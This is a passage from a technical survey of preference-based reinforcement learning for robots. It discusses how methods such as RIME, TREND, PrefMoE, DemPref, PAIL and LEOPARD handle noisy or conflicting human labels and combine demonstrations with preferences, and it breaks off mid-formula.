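Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, added a filter to PEBBLE, the method without denoising that appeared in the trust experiments above. Their procedure is:

1. Let the robot explore without a task, with a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Train the policy and the reward model on this exploration reward.
2. Ask the annotator to compare a batch of clips, and add the labels to the dataset.
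3. Calculate how far each label diverges from the reward model's prediction.
4. Keep the labels below a lower threshold, reverse those above an upper threshold, and ignore the rest for now.
5. Train the reward model on the kept and reversed labels, use it to recalculate the rewards of all stored experience, and continue training the policy. Then return to step 2.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a definite preference is just the Bradley–Terry loss. The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$, the model gives each of them a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The reversed label on the same pair then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least

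$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If correct labels have a loss of at most $\rho=0.1$, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35, and the two groups are easy to separate. But once $\rho$ exceeds $\ln2\approx0.69$, the minimum loss for a wrong label is lower than $\rho$, so the groups may overlap. Any dataset with close pairs will reach that point, because both possible labels on a close pair have a loss of about 0.69.

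RIME therefore adds a margin:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}}=-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}+w_t\,s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the divergences, and $w_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin protects correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour, which may have a high loss only because the policy has just reached new states. For $\rho$, RIME uses the largest loss among the labels in the last update. RIME fixes the upper threshold at $3\ln10\approx6.9$, so it reverses a label only if the model gives it a probability below one in a thousand.

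Suppose that $\rho=0.7$ and $s=0.8$. The lower threshold then starts at 3.1 and falls to 1.5.

| Predicted gap that the label contradicts | Loss | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | kept | kept |
| 3 | 3.05 | kept | ignored |
| 5 | 5.01 | ignored | ignored |
| 7 | 7.00 | reversed | reversed |

The warm start in step 1 addresses two problems. First, a filter that relies on a randomly initialised reward model would make arbitrary decisions early on, and training on those decisions would reinforce them. Second, PEBBLE discards its value network after exploration, and under noisy labels the policy then loses much of what it has learned. Because RIME's reward model already reproduces the exploration reward, the policy, value network and reward model can all carry over. However, the exploration reward is unrelated to the task, so the warm start gives the filter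 no information about which behaviour the annotator wants.

#### Scores with random flips

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on three walking or running robots from the DeepMind Control Suite and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. A program labelled 50-step clips by their true return and then reversed some labels at random, at five error rates of up to 30%. The table gives averages over all five rates, with ten runs at each. Scores are true return for the first three tasks and success rate for the last three.

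| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Walk | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah-Run | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped-Walk | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Sweep Into | 19.1% | 52.0% |
| Hammer | 26.2% | 42.3% |

Three other methods, SURF, RUNE and MRN, did worse than PEBBLE on every task. They were designed to learn from fewer labels, which seems to have made them more sensitive to wrong ones.

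The experiment gave all methods more labels at higher error rates. With 500 labels on Walker-Walk, RIME's return fell from 909 when 10% of the labels were wrong to 493 when 30% were wrong. With 1,000 labels, its return at the 30% error rate was 741.

At 30% wrong labels, Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method:

| Version | Walker-Walk | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22.0% |
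| Warm start only | 483 | 25.8% |
| Both thresholds, no warm start | 457 | 64.7% |
| Warm start and lower threshold | 693 | 51.4% |
| Full RIME | 741 | 80.0% |

The filter helped little on Walker-Walk without a warm start, probably because 1,000 labels were too few for it to recover from its early mistakes. On Button Press, which had 20,000 labels, the filter produced most of the improvement even without a warm start.

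Simpler methods sometimes came close to RIME. One drops a growing share of the highest-loss labels, up to 30%, which gave it an advantage because that limit matched the true error rate. It reached 74.1% on Button Press and 295 on Quadruped-Walk, where RIME reached 301. Training with the mean absolute error, which for two options amounts to the symmetric sigmoid loss, reached 71.2% on Button Press but only 17.8% on Hammer, where RIME reached 58.5%.

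In a small test with human labels, five students with no knowledge of robotics taught Hopper to do backflips. They gave 100 labels per method without knowing which method had produced each clip. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

### TREND: three models that select for one another

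A reward model that filters its own training data can make a mistake permanent. Each update on a wrong label lowers its loss, which makes the model more likely to keep it. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, interrupt this loop by having each model select data for another one, much as RIL-Co's two classifiers do. They also use one to three expert demonstrations:

1. Train the policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning, instead of letting the robot explore.
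2. Collect preference labels on the policy's behaviour.
3. For each batch of labels, have each of three reward models find the 60% with the lowest loss.
4. Train model 2 on model 1's selection, model 3 on model 2's, and model 1 on model 3's.
5. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, with an added penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions. Then return to step 2.

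The three models start with different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so they are less likely to memorise the same wrong labels. In step 5, demonstrations make up half of each policy batch at first and a quarter later. They train the policy directly and don't help the reward models find errors.

On Hammer with 40% of labels reversed, TREND kept 60% of the labels, and about 80% of those were correct. Of every 100 labels, it therefore discarded about 28 wrong ones and 12 correct ones. This halved the error rate but lost a fifth of the correct labels. If only 20% of the labels were wrong, keeping 60% would discard at least 20 correct labels per 100, even with perfect selection. Huang and colleagues suggest matching the share kept to the estimated fraction of correct labels, which a user would have to know.

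TREND was tested on Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels reversed, using five runs each. At 40%, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse, even with the same demonstrations added, and so did behavioural cloning alone.

The contribution of each part is clearest on Button Press with 40% wrong labels, where PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model selection raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. On Hammer, models that trained on their own selections did better than PEBBLE but worse than models that exchanged selections. TREND's highest scores therefore depend on both filtering and a little expert help, and a user without demonstrations should expect much lower success rates.

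### The simulated annotators

Most of these scores depend on annotators from B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each is a program that knows the true reward and departs from it in a particular way:

| Annotator | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Random (stochastic) | chooses with noisy-rational probabilities |
| Short-sighted (myopic) | gives more weight to rewards near the end of each clip |
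| Mistaken | finds the better clip, then reverses the label with probability $\varepsilon$ |
| Skipping | gives no label if both clips have low returns |
| Indifferent (equal) | gives each clip half a vote if their returns are close |

The short-sighted annotator multiplies the reward at step $t$ of an $H$-step clip by $\gamma^{H-t}$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight. The indifferent annotator needs a larger difference to prefer one clip as the robot improves, because its threshold for a tie is proportional to the current policy's average return. If that average is 600 over 1,000 steps, it treats two 50-step clips as equal when their total rewards differ by less than 3 points.

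Skipping and indifferent annotators never rank the worse clip higher, so they test whether a method can cope with missing or vague labels rather than wrong ones. The mistaken annotator does the most damage. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that a 10% error rate could badly reduce performance. RIME and TREND both use the mistaken annotator for their main tests.

The short-sighted annotator is the only one in this list whose wrong labels follow a fixed rule. Cheng and colleagues report that, with this annotator, RIME scored 952 on Walker-Walk and PEBBLE scored 763. But RIME also led by 959 to 877 when every label was correct, so part of its advantage on this task does not come from removing errors. On Hammer, RIME succeeded 71% of the time with the short-sighted annotator and 56% with the perfect one. Short-sighted labels can hardly be better than perfect ones, so this difference probably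 reflects the large variation between the five runs.

The mistaken annotator also makes filtering look safer than it may be with people. Its labels always favor the clip with the higher return until some are reversed at random, so every label that contradicts the true order is an error. A noisy-rational person would honestly rank Hopper run B above run A 27% of the time, and the reward model's estimate of the gap between the runs depends on that fraction. If a filter removed half of those minority labels, the estimated gap would grow from 1 to 1.7.

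### Errors that follow a rule

The argument for using the loss to find wrong labels assumes that these labels have no pattern. Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of Hopper clips and gets 30 wrong. If the errors are random, a reward model that has not yet memorised them does best by predicting the correct order with 70% confidence. Each correct label then has a loss of 0.36, and each wrong label has a loss of 1.20.

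Now suppose all 30 errors involve clips in which Hopper moves faster than three metres per second, which looks out of control to the annotator. The network's input includes speed, so it can learn a reward that rises with speed up to three metres per second and falls above that. This reward fits all 100 labels, so the loss falls as easily on the wrong labels as on the correct ones. If another annotator then correctly prefers a very fast clip, that label has a high loss, and the filter may drop or reverse it.

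*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on label errors that depend on what the clips contain. It varied which labels were wrong while keeping the overall error rate between 10% and 40%. The table gives RIME's mean true return over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Walker-Walk | Cheetah-Run | Quadruped-Walk |
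|---|---|---|---|
| On random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On clips with similar states and actions | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips with different torque levels | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| On pairs with the smallest predicted gap | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On clips that are similar and have a small predicted gap | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Across three robots, four error rates and eight kinds of patterned error, RIME scored lower than it did with random errors in 65 of 96 cases. It did worse with all eight kinds than with random errors on Cheetah-Run and Quadruped-Walk, but better with all eight on Walker-Walk. Many of the individual differences are uncertain because standard deviations were often above 100.

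Errors on similar clips can be mild, like the swaps between neighbours in T-REX's rankings, because the clips usually have similar returns. Errors on pairs with a small *predicted* gap can be much worse. Early in training, the reward model may predict nearly equal returns for two very different clips because it has not yet learned what separates them, and a wrong label pushes it the wrong way. When 40% of labels had errors of this kind, RIME's return on Cheetah-Run was 2, compared with 309 when the errors were random. Human annotators don't see the reward model's predictions, so this is a stress test rather than a realistic model of human mistakes. People more plausibly make errors on similar clips.

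#### Does the filter make things worse?

According to the paper's abstract, methods without denoising can outperform the noise-robust method, RIME, in most settings. This is true only if RIME is compared with the best of several methods in each setting. In the published final returns for the three robots, at least one of PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF beat RIME in 45 of the 84 combinations of robot, error rate and type of patterned error (leaving out errors designed to evade RIME's filter). Individually, PEBBLE beat it in 30 and RUNE in 33, mostly on Cheetah-Run. A user has to choose one method in advance, so RIME would still have been the better choice more often than not, but its advantage was much less reliable than it appeared in the original tests.

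RIME's filter can lower returns, as it did on the Hammer task. With 10% random errors, RIME earned a return of 4,058 and PEBBLE earned 2,478. When the same share of errors fell on similar clips, RIME's return dropped to 1,378 and PEBBLE's to 2,002.

Li and colleagues also tried giving the learner information about where to expect errors. On Walker-Walk, with errors concentrated on similar clips, they left out the most similar pairs in proportion to the known error rate. This consistently beat RIME alone. Dropping the most similar half of the pairs, without using the error rate, still beat RIME at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions require knowing what kind of mistake the annotator makes.

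#### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can replace human annotators, but they make systematic errors. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to label images from CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a Meta-World task in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal. For comparison, they then trained on labels with random errors at the same rate.

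| Task | Model size | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model got nearly half of its CartPole labels wrong, but the policy still learned to balance the pole reasonably well. Most errors involved images where the pole leaned at almost the same angle, so the labels on clearly different images were still useful. Random errors at the same rate also affected the labels on clearly different images, and training failed. The other comparisons show no consistent advantage for either kind of error. The results for the two larger models come from single runs, and no policy solved the soccer task.

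Huang and colleagues found that filtering such labels did help on Drawer Open, where 36.4% of the labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, were wrong. Training on all the labels gave a success rate of about 20%, or 40% with one added demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. On Hammer and Button Press, however, the error rate rose to as much as 50%, and TREND also performed poorly. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the harm from those errors would not depend on the error rate alone.

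### Annotators who disagree

Some labels conflict because annotators care about different things, one about speed, for example, and another about smooth movement. A filter that trusts the majority would discard the other annotator's honest judgements. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, keep all the labels and give the reward model several ways to evaluate a clip. The model contains four "experts", which are parts of a neural network rather than people. A gating network looks at the whole clip $\tau$ and gives each expert a weight $g_k$, so that the reward at step $t$ is

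$$\hat r_t(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}g_k(\tau)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\tau).$$

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for relying on some experts much more than others. Without this penalty, one expert came to dominate within 1,000 passes through the data.

Yuan and colleagues compared PrefMoE with an offline version of RIME, which filters a fixed set of labels instead of collecting new ones. The labels for walking and maze tasks came from 100 crowdworkers. Scores for those tasks are normalised returns multiplied by 100, and scores for manipulation tasks are success rates. The table averages the published results for individual tasks.

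| Tasks | Per-step reward model | Offline RIME | PrefMMT (one expert) | PrefMoE (four experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six locomotion tasks | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Two mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five manipulation tasks | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Offline RIME scores each step separately, while PrefMoE takes the preceding steps into account, so PrefMoE's lead does not isolate the value of experts over filtering. It is fairer to compare each method with a simpler model that uses the same kind of network. In those comparisons, adding the filter raised scores by about 7 points on locomotion and 5 on mazes, and adding experts raised them by about 6 on each. Neither made much difference on manipulation, where the filter lowered the score on three of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the filter removed ambiguous but informative labels there.

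They then reversed additional labels at random on the locomotion tasks. For each extra 10% reversed, offline RIME lost about 2.5 points, PrefMoE 3.4 and PrefMMT 6.8. With an extra 30% reversed, offline RIME overtook PrefMMT, 59.8 to 57.0, but PrefMoE stayed well ahead of both. RIME's filter is therefore most useful against random errors, which it was designed to remove.

PrefMoE still assigns each clip a single reward. Its gating network isn't given the annotator's identity, so conflicting labels from two people on the same pair push the prediction in opposite directions, as they would in an ordinary reward model. The experts can help when different kinds of clip need different criteria, but they can't represent two people with different goals. Annotator-specific trust values, described in the previous section, use the annotator's identity but treat disagreement as a difference in reliability.

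### Wrong labels or a different criterion?

A human label is usually called "wrong" when it contradicts the benchmark's reward. By that standard, human labels in some datasets are wrong more often than random labels would be. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined human labels for two Adroit datasets in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen. The labels contradicted the benchmark's reward 60% of the time in pen-human and 55% of the time in pen-cloned. The paper treats these contradictions as noise.

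Annotators who clicked carelessly would contradict the summed reward on about 50% of labels. With 100 independent labels, 60 contradictions would be two standard deviations above that rate, which is unlikely but could be chance. With 1,000 labels, 600 contradictions would be more than six standard deviations above it, and would mean that the annotators were systematically following something other than the summed reward.

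The learned policies' scores also suggest that these labels differ from random errors. In a separate test on Quadruped tasks, Yang and colleagues found that preference-based methods performed poorly once random errors approached 50%. Yet on the Adroit data, their own method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, while another method, LiRE, scored 4.5 and 14.4. The first method's high scores would be surprising if it had learned the reward backwards. Perhaps the labels had little influence because the policy also learned to copy actions in the recorded data, or perhaps they contain useful information that the sum of rewards in a short clip does not capture.

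Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a criterion that would produce such labels. They argue that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, not how much reward it contains. For a task without randomness, they define a clip's *regret* as

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\text{reward in the clip}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

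where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy could still earn from state $s$. Regret is zero if every action in the clip is optimal and positive otherwise. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is $\sigma(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)$, so this is still a noisy-rational model, but with regret in place of return.

One short Hopper clip might show the robot hopping quickly and then tipping too far forward to recover. Another might show it starting off balance and steadying itself.

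| | $V^*$ at the start | Reward in the clip | $V^*$ at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then toppling | 2,000 | 150 | 10 | 1,840 |
| Slow recovery | 1,500 | 60 | 1,430 | 10 |

Measured in thousands, the difference in regret is 1.83, so the regret model gives an 86% chance of preferring the recovery. B-Pref's mistaken annotator would start by preferring the fast clip because it contains more reward. An analysis like the one on Adroit would count a preference for the recovery as an error, and a filter might remove it. But someone who wants Hopper to keep hopping has good reason to prefer the recovery.

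Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers in a grid world where a vehicle makes deliveries. Regret predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to policies that better matched the task's true reward. They also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, which isn't always true of preferences based on summed reward. For example, if annotators compare summed reward and never make mistakes, their preferences give only the order of the outcomes, which was not enough to choose between the cautious and fast gaits in the previous section.

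The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful for people who don't know the task. It is also harder to use, because $V^*$ depends on the reward the learner is trying to find, and Knox and colleagues had to approximate $V^*$ in their learning experiments. Their human data come from a simple grid world, so the results don't show that regret explains the Adroit labels.

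Researchers could test this by recalculating the Adroit disagreement with regret instead of summed reward. If the disagreement fell from 60% to well below half, most of the supposed errors would be consistent judgements based on a different criterion. Asking annotators to label the same pairs again would identify careless answers, since those would often change. Relabelling would not distinguish a different criterion from a shared misunderstanding, because annotators would repeat their first answer in both cases.

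## How are demonstrations and preferences combined in one reward?

People can often judge a robot's behaviour better than they can control it, but each judgement conveys little information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) therefore treat demonstrations and preferences as complementary, with demonstrations more informative and preferences more accurate. TREND trains the policy on demonstrations and the reward on preferences. A method that fits one reward to both has to decide how much weight to give each, which matters most when they disagree.

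### A demonstrator and an annotator who disagree

Suppose only two rewards are possible. The Hopper runs A, B and C have returns of 3, 2 and 0 under reward 1, and 2, 3 and 0 under reward 2. A demonstrator shows A, and an annotator prefers B to A. Both follow the noisy-rational model, with coefficients $\beta_D$ for the demonstrator and $\beta_P$ for the annotator.

1. The demonstrator shows A with probability $e^{3\beta_D}/Z$ under reward 1 and $e^{2\beta_D}/Z$ under reward 2. The total $Z$ is the same for both, so the demonstration multiplies the odds of reward 1 by $e^{\beta_D}$.
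2. The annotator prefers B with probability $\sigma(-\beta_P)$ under reward 1 and $\sigma(\beta_P)$ under reward 2. The label multiplies the odds of reward 1 by $e^{-\beta_P}$.
3. If the two rewards were equally likely at the start, the final odds are the product of these factors:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{reward 1})}{P(\text{reward 2})}=\beta_D-\beta_P.$$

The answer therefore depends on the assumed reliabilities. With $\beta_D=3$ and $\beta_P=1$, reward 1 has a probability of 88%. Swapping the two coefficients reduces it to 12%, and setting them equal makes it 50%.

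With $n_D$ independent demonstrations of A and $n_P$ independent labels for B, the log odds become $n_D\beta_D-n_P\beta_P$. Four labels at $\beta_P=1$ outweigh one demonstration at $\beta_D=3$, giving reward 2 a probability of 73%. The formula gives each of the four labels full weight even if the same bad camera angle caused them all.

High coefficients can also produce confidence in a reward that neither person indicated. If a third candidate reward gives A and B returns of 2.5 each and C a return of 0, it gets a probability of 39% when both coefficients are 1. When both are 10, it gets 99.96%, because the other two rewards each require a mistake to which the model assigns almost no probability. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, warn about this kind of result. If the model of at least one source is wrong, every reward may make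 some of the data very improbable, and normalising these tiny probabilities can produce a meaningless answer.

### What happens when β is wrong

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much the assumed coefficient $\beta$ matters. They simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops in small grid worlds. To estimate $\beta$, they collected five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards and chose the value that made this feedback most probable. They then inferred an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

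When the feedback was very noisy, the default of $\beta=1$ led to much worse rewards than the fitted value, which did about as well as the true one. Setting $\beta$ too high did more harm than setting it too low, because it makes each mistake count for more, whereas a low value only leaves the learner uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

They also give a proof that a low $\beta$ is harmless if the person is perfect, because the true reward remains a best fit at any $\beta$. But the proof leaves out the normalising term, and with it included, a wrong reward can fit better than the true one. At $\beta=1$, returns of 5, 0 and 0 give a demonstration of A a probability of 99%, while the true returns of 3, 2 and 0 give it 71%. The experiments support the advice better than the proof does.

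When the two sources conflict, a low estimate of $\beta$ for one of them is not necessarily cautious. If the correct values are $\beta_D=3$ and $\beta_P=1$, halving both reduces the probability of reward 1 from 88% to 73%. Lowering only $\beta_D$, to 0.5, reduces it to 38%, so the learner favours the other reward.

The coefficient also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. When Ghosal and colleagues gave all feedback types the same $\beta$, demonstrations were more informative at high values and comparisons at low ones. A demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, so a very noisy demonstrator will often choose an uninformative one. For a comparison, the learner can pick two trajectories that help distinguish between the likely rewards.

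Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some simulated people who made systematic errors, such as caring too much about immediate reward, but not with those who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. In a study with seven real users, the controls for giving demonstrations were deliberately slippery. The fitted coefficient improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Calibration requires people to pursue a reward assigned by researchers, which may be difficult outside an experiment.

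### Demonstrations first, then questions

Palan and colleagues use demonstrations to narrow down the possible rewards before asking any questions. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the return is a weighted sum of known features, $w^\top\Phi(\tau)$, where the weight vector has length at most 1:

1. Treat all weight vectors as equally likely, then multiply the probability of each by $\exp\big(\beta_D\sum_i w^\top\Phi(\tau_i)\big)$, where the $\tau_i$ are the demonstrations.
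2. Generate two trajectories for which either answer would rule out a lot of the remaining probability.
3. Ask the user which is better, update the probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, and return to step 2.

The first step omits $Z(\theta)$, the term in maximum-entropy inference that compares the demonstration with other possible trajectories. If every Hopper trajectory includes a lot of time upright, one demonstration still raises the weight on staying upright, even though that feature doesn't distinguish it from the other trajectories. The preference questions have to correct such errors.

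In a variant called iterated correction, the user ranks the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one takes the demonstration's place in the next question. This lets people overrule their own demonstrations, which is useful if they know what they want but can't operate the controls well enough to show it.

In simulation, Palan and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. With one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref did as well as the same procedure without demonstrations did after 30 questions on a driving task, 35 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Fetch Reach (moving a robot arm to a goal).

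On Fetch Reach, three demonstrations worked worse than one, but still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, which concentrated the initial probabilities further from the true weights. In the two-source example, tripling the number of demonstrations triples the number of opposing labels needed to cancel them. Iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. On the driving task, matching the result of 10 questions with iterated correction took well over 25 questions without it when the demonstration was poor, and about 20 when the demonstration was good.

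Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm, using either DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, or five demonstrations alone. They judged that DemPref's robot did the task better, and they preferred to use DemPref (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier, and several complained about the 45 seconds it took to generate each question. With demonstrations alone, the learned reward often put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the arm never reached for the goal. The study had no group that used only preferences, so it does not show how much the demonstration contributed.

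### Rewards that keep up with the learner

DemPref keeps collecting preferences about new trajectories, but many datasets contain preferences only about old recordings. A reward fitted to those recordings can be wrong about what the learner does later. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (Zhang, Bao and Kashima, 2024) shows this on Pusher, where a robot arm must push a cylinder to a target. An untrained policy moved the arm to places far from those in the recordings, and a reward fitted to 1,225 comparisons did not rank its behaviour correctly. The resulting policy had a normalised return of −4.23, far below the random policy's 0. The paper's adversarial method, PbAIL, adds "virtual" preferences that rank recorded state-action pairs above the learner's own. Since these become wrong once the learner performs better than the recordings, a network estimates how reliable each one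 is. PbAIL scored 0.71 on Pusher, compared with 0.39 without the reliability estimates and 0.37 for the recordings. However, CAIL, which uses rankings to weight demonstrations, beat PbAIL on three of four datasets with human preferences.

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) presents AILP, which adds preferences to a discriminator that is retrained as the learner changes. An ordinary discriminator cannot rank trajectories once training has succeeded, so AILP corrects for the current policy's action probabilities. With a perfect discriminator, an action's score is then the log-probability that the demonstrator would take it. AILP adds a penalty, with a weight the designer chooses, when these scores rank a preferred trajectory below the alternative. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025)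 objects that the demonstration and preference losses may push the reward in conflicting directions.

### Preferences that choose what to imitate

Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, avoid training the policy directly on a preference reward. In their method, PAIL, preferences only determine which trajectories to imitate:

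1. Ask for preferences between segments of the demonstrations, and fit an ensemble of reward models to the answers.
2. Give each demonstration $\tau$ a weight proportional to $e^{\hat R(\tau)/T}$, where $\hat R$ is its predicted return and $T$ controls how evenly the weight spreads.
3. Train a discriminator and a policy to imitate the weighted demonstrations.
4. At intervals, add some of the learner's recent trajectories to the demonstrations, favouring those with high predicted returns. Ask for more preferences, then update the reward models and the weights.

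Cao and colleagues write $\beta$ for $T$, but a larger value of their $\beta$ weakens selection, whereas a larger rationality coefficient strengthens it. With one demonstration each of A, B and C, predicted returns of 3, 2 and 0, and $T=1$, the weights equal the noisy-rational probabilities at a rationality coefficient of 1, so A gets 70.5% of the weight. If the annotator's preferences lead to predicted returns of 2, 3 and 0 instead, B gets the largest weight. The preferences determine the outcome of the conflict, but the policy can only imitate behaviour that somebody demonstrated or that the learner has already tried.

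Cao and colleagues tested this with 10 demonstrations per dataset and preferences that always matched the true reward. The table shows normalised returns averaged over 15 datasets for five MuJoCo robots and three datasets for DeepMind Control Suite robots. The return of the best demonstration in each dataset averaged 0.68 for MuJoCo and 0.88 for the Control Suite.

| Datasets | Preferences | PEBBLE | PEBBLE, starting from a clone | AILP | PAIL |
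|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 60 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| MuJoCo | 1,400 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Control Suite | 60 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Control Suite | 1,400 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

PAIL's advantage is clearest with few preferences. On the Control Suite, methods that optimise the preference reward directly nearly matched it once they had 1,400 preferences. Some other figures are hard to interpret. For example, PEBBLE's return on Hopper fell from 0.78 to 0.29 when it received more correct labels.

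The reward model's accuracy helps explain why weighting worked. On Cheetah-Run, its predictions correlated with the true reward at 0.86 on the demonstrations, including those added during training, but at only 0.12 on the behaviour that PEBBLE produced during its own training. A policy trained directly on this reward would therefore have received poor guidance in unfamiliar states.

On Walker2d, weighting alone brought the policy close to the best demonstration, and adding the learner's own trajectories improved it further. That second step could amplify a mistake in the preferences, because a faulty reward model would select faulty trajectories as new demonstrations. Cao and colleagues leave noisy preferences to future work. They also note that PAIL weights whole trajectories, so it cannot select only the good part of a trajectory that has both good and bad parts.

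### Orderings in a single loss

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, convert both sources into statements that one trajectory ranks above others. Their method, LEOPARD, gives each trajectory $\tau$ that ranks above at least one other the probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta \hat R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta \hat R(\tau)}+\sum_{\tau'\text{ below }\tau}e^{\beta \hat R(\tau')}}.$$

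A preference label ranks only one trajectory below $\tau$, so its term is the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration ranks above everything the learner has produced. If someone demonstrates A and the learner has produced B and C, the term for A is the noisy-rational probability of choosing A from A, B and C. Demonstrations of what not to do rank below the learner's behaviour. The same loss can also include rankings among demonstrations.

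LEOPARD alternates between collecting preferences on the learner's behaviour, fitting the reward to all the data so far, and training the policy. This keeps both sources in use throughout. A reward fitted first to demonstrations and then to preferences may lose information from the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also learn from both sources at once in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*. They test their approach on simulated robots and language models, and report especially large gains when one source supplies much more data than the other.

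If LEOPARD's loss is below $\ln2\approx0.69$, the reward satisfies every ordering, which is impossible when sources conflict. For example, if one source ranks A above B with $\beta=3$ and the other ranks B above A with $\beta=1$, minimising the sum of their loss terms puts A's reward only 0.45 above B's. The learned reward partly satisfies each source but doesn't show that they disagreed.

The loss also weights sources by the length of their higher-ranked trajectories, so on HalfCheetah, one 1,000-step demonstration counts about as much as 31 preferences between 32-step segments, regardless of the quality of either.

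Brown, Ek and Mullins compared LEOPARD with a simplified AILP and with a staged method that fits demonstrations first. The table gives the mean true return over 16 runs, with each competitor at its best setting. The columns marked "both" use half as many demonstrations and half as many preferences as the single-source columns.

| Task | LEOPARD, preferences | LEOPARD, demonstrations | LEOPARD, both | Staged, both | AILP, both |
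|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | 1 | −172 |

LEOPARD was far better than its competitors at using both demonstrations and preferences, but using both never clearly beat using demonstrations alone. Using both scored higher on HalfCheetah and Cliff Walking, though within the statistical uncertainty, and lower on the other two tasks. Preferences may still help in practice by replacing some demonstrations, which are often harder to obtain.

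These demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward, so ranking them above the learner's behaviour was usually correct. With a poor demonstrator, the same rule would cause errors. For example, if the demonstration has a return of 2 and the learner reaches 3, LEOPARD still labels the learner's run as worse. Preferences between the learner's own trajectories could offset this only indirectly, by showing which features make one run better than another.

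### A separate likelihood for each source

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, keep a separate model of how each kind of feedback arises. All the models depend on the same unknown reward $R$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R\mid \text{data})\propto P(R)\prod_m P(\text{data}_m\mid R),$$

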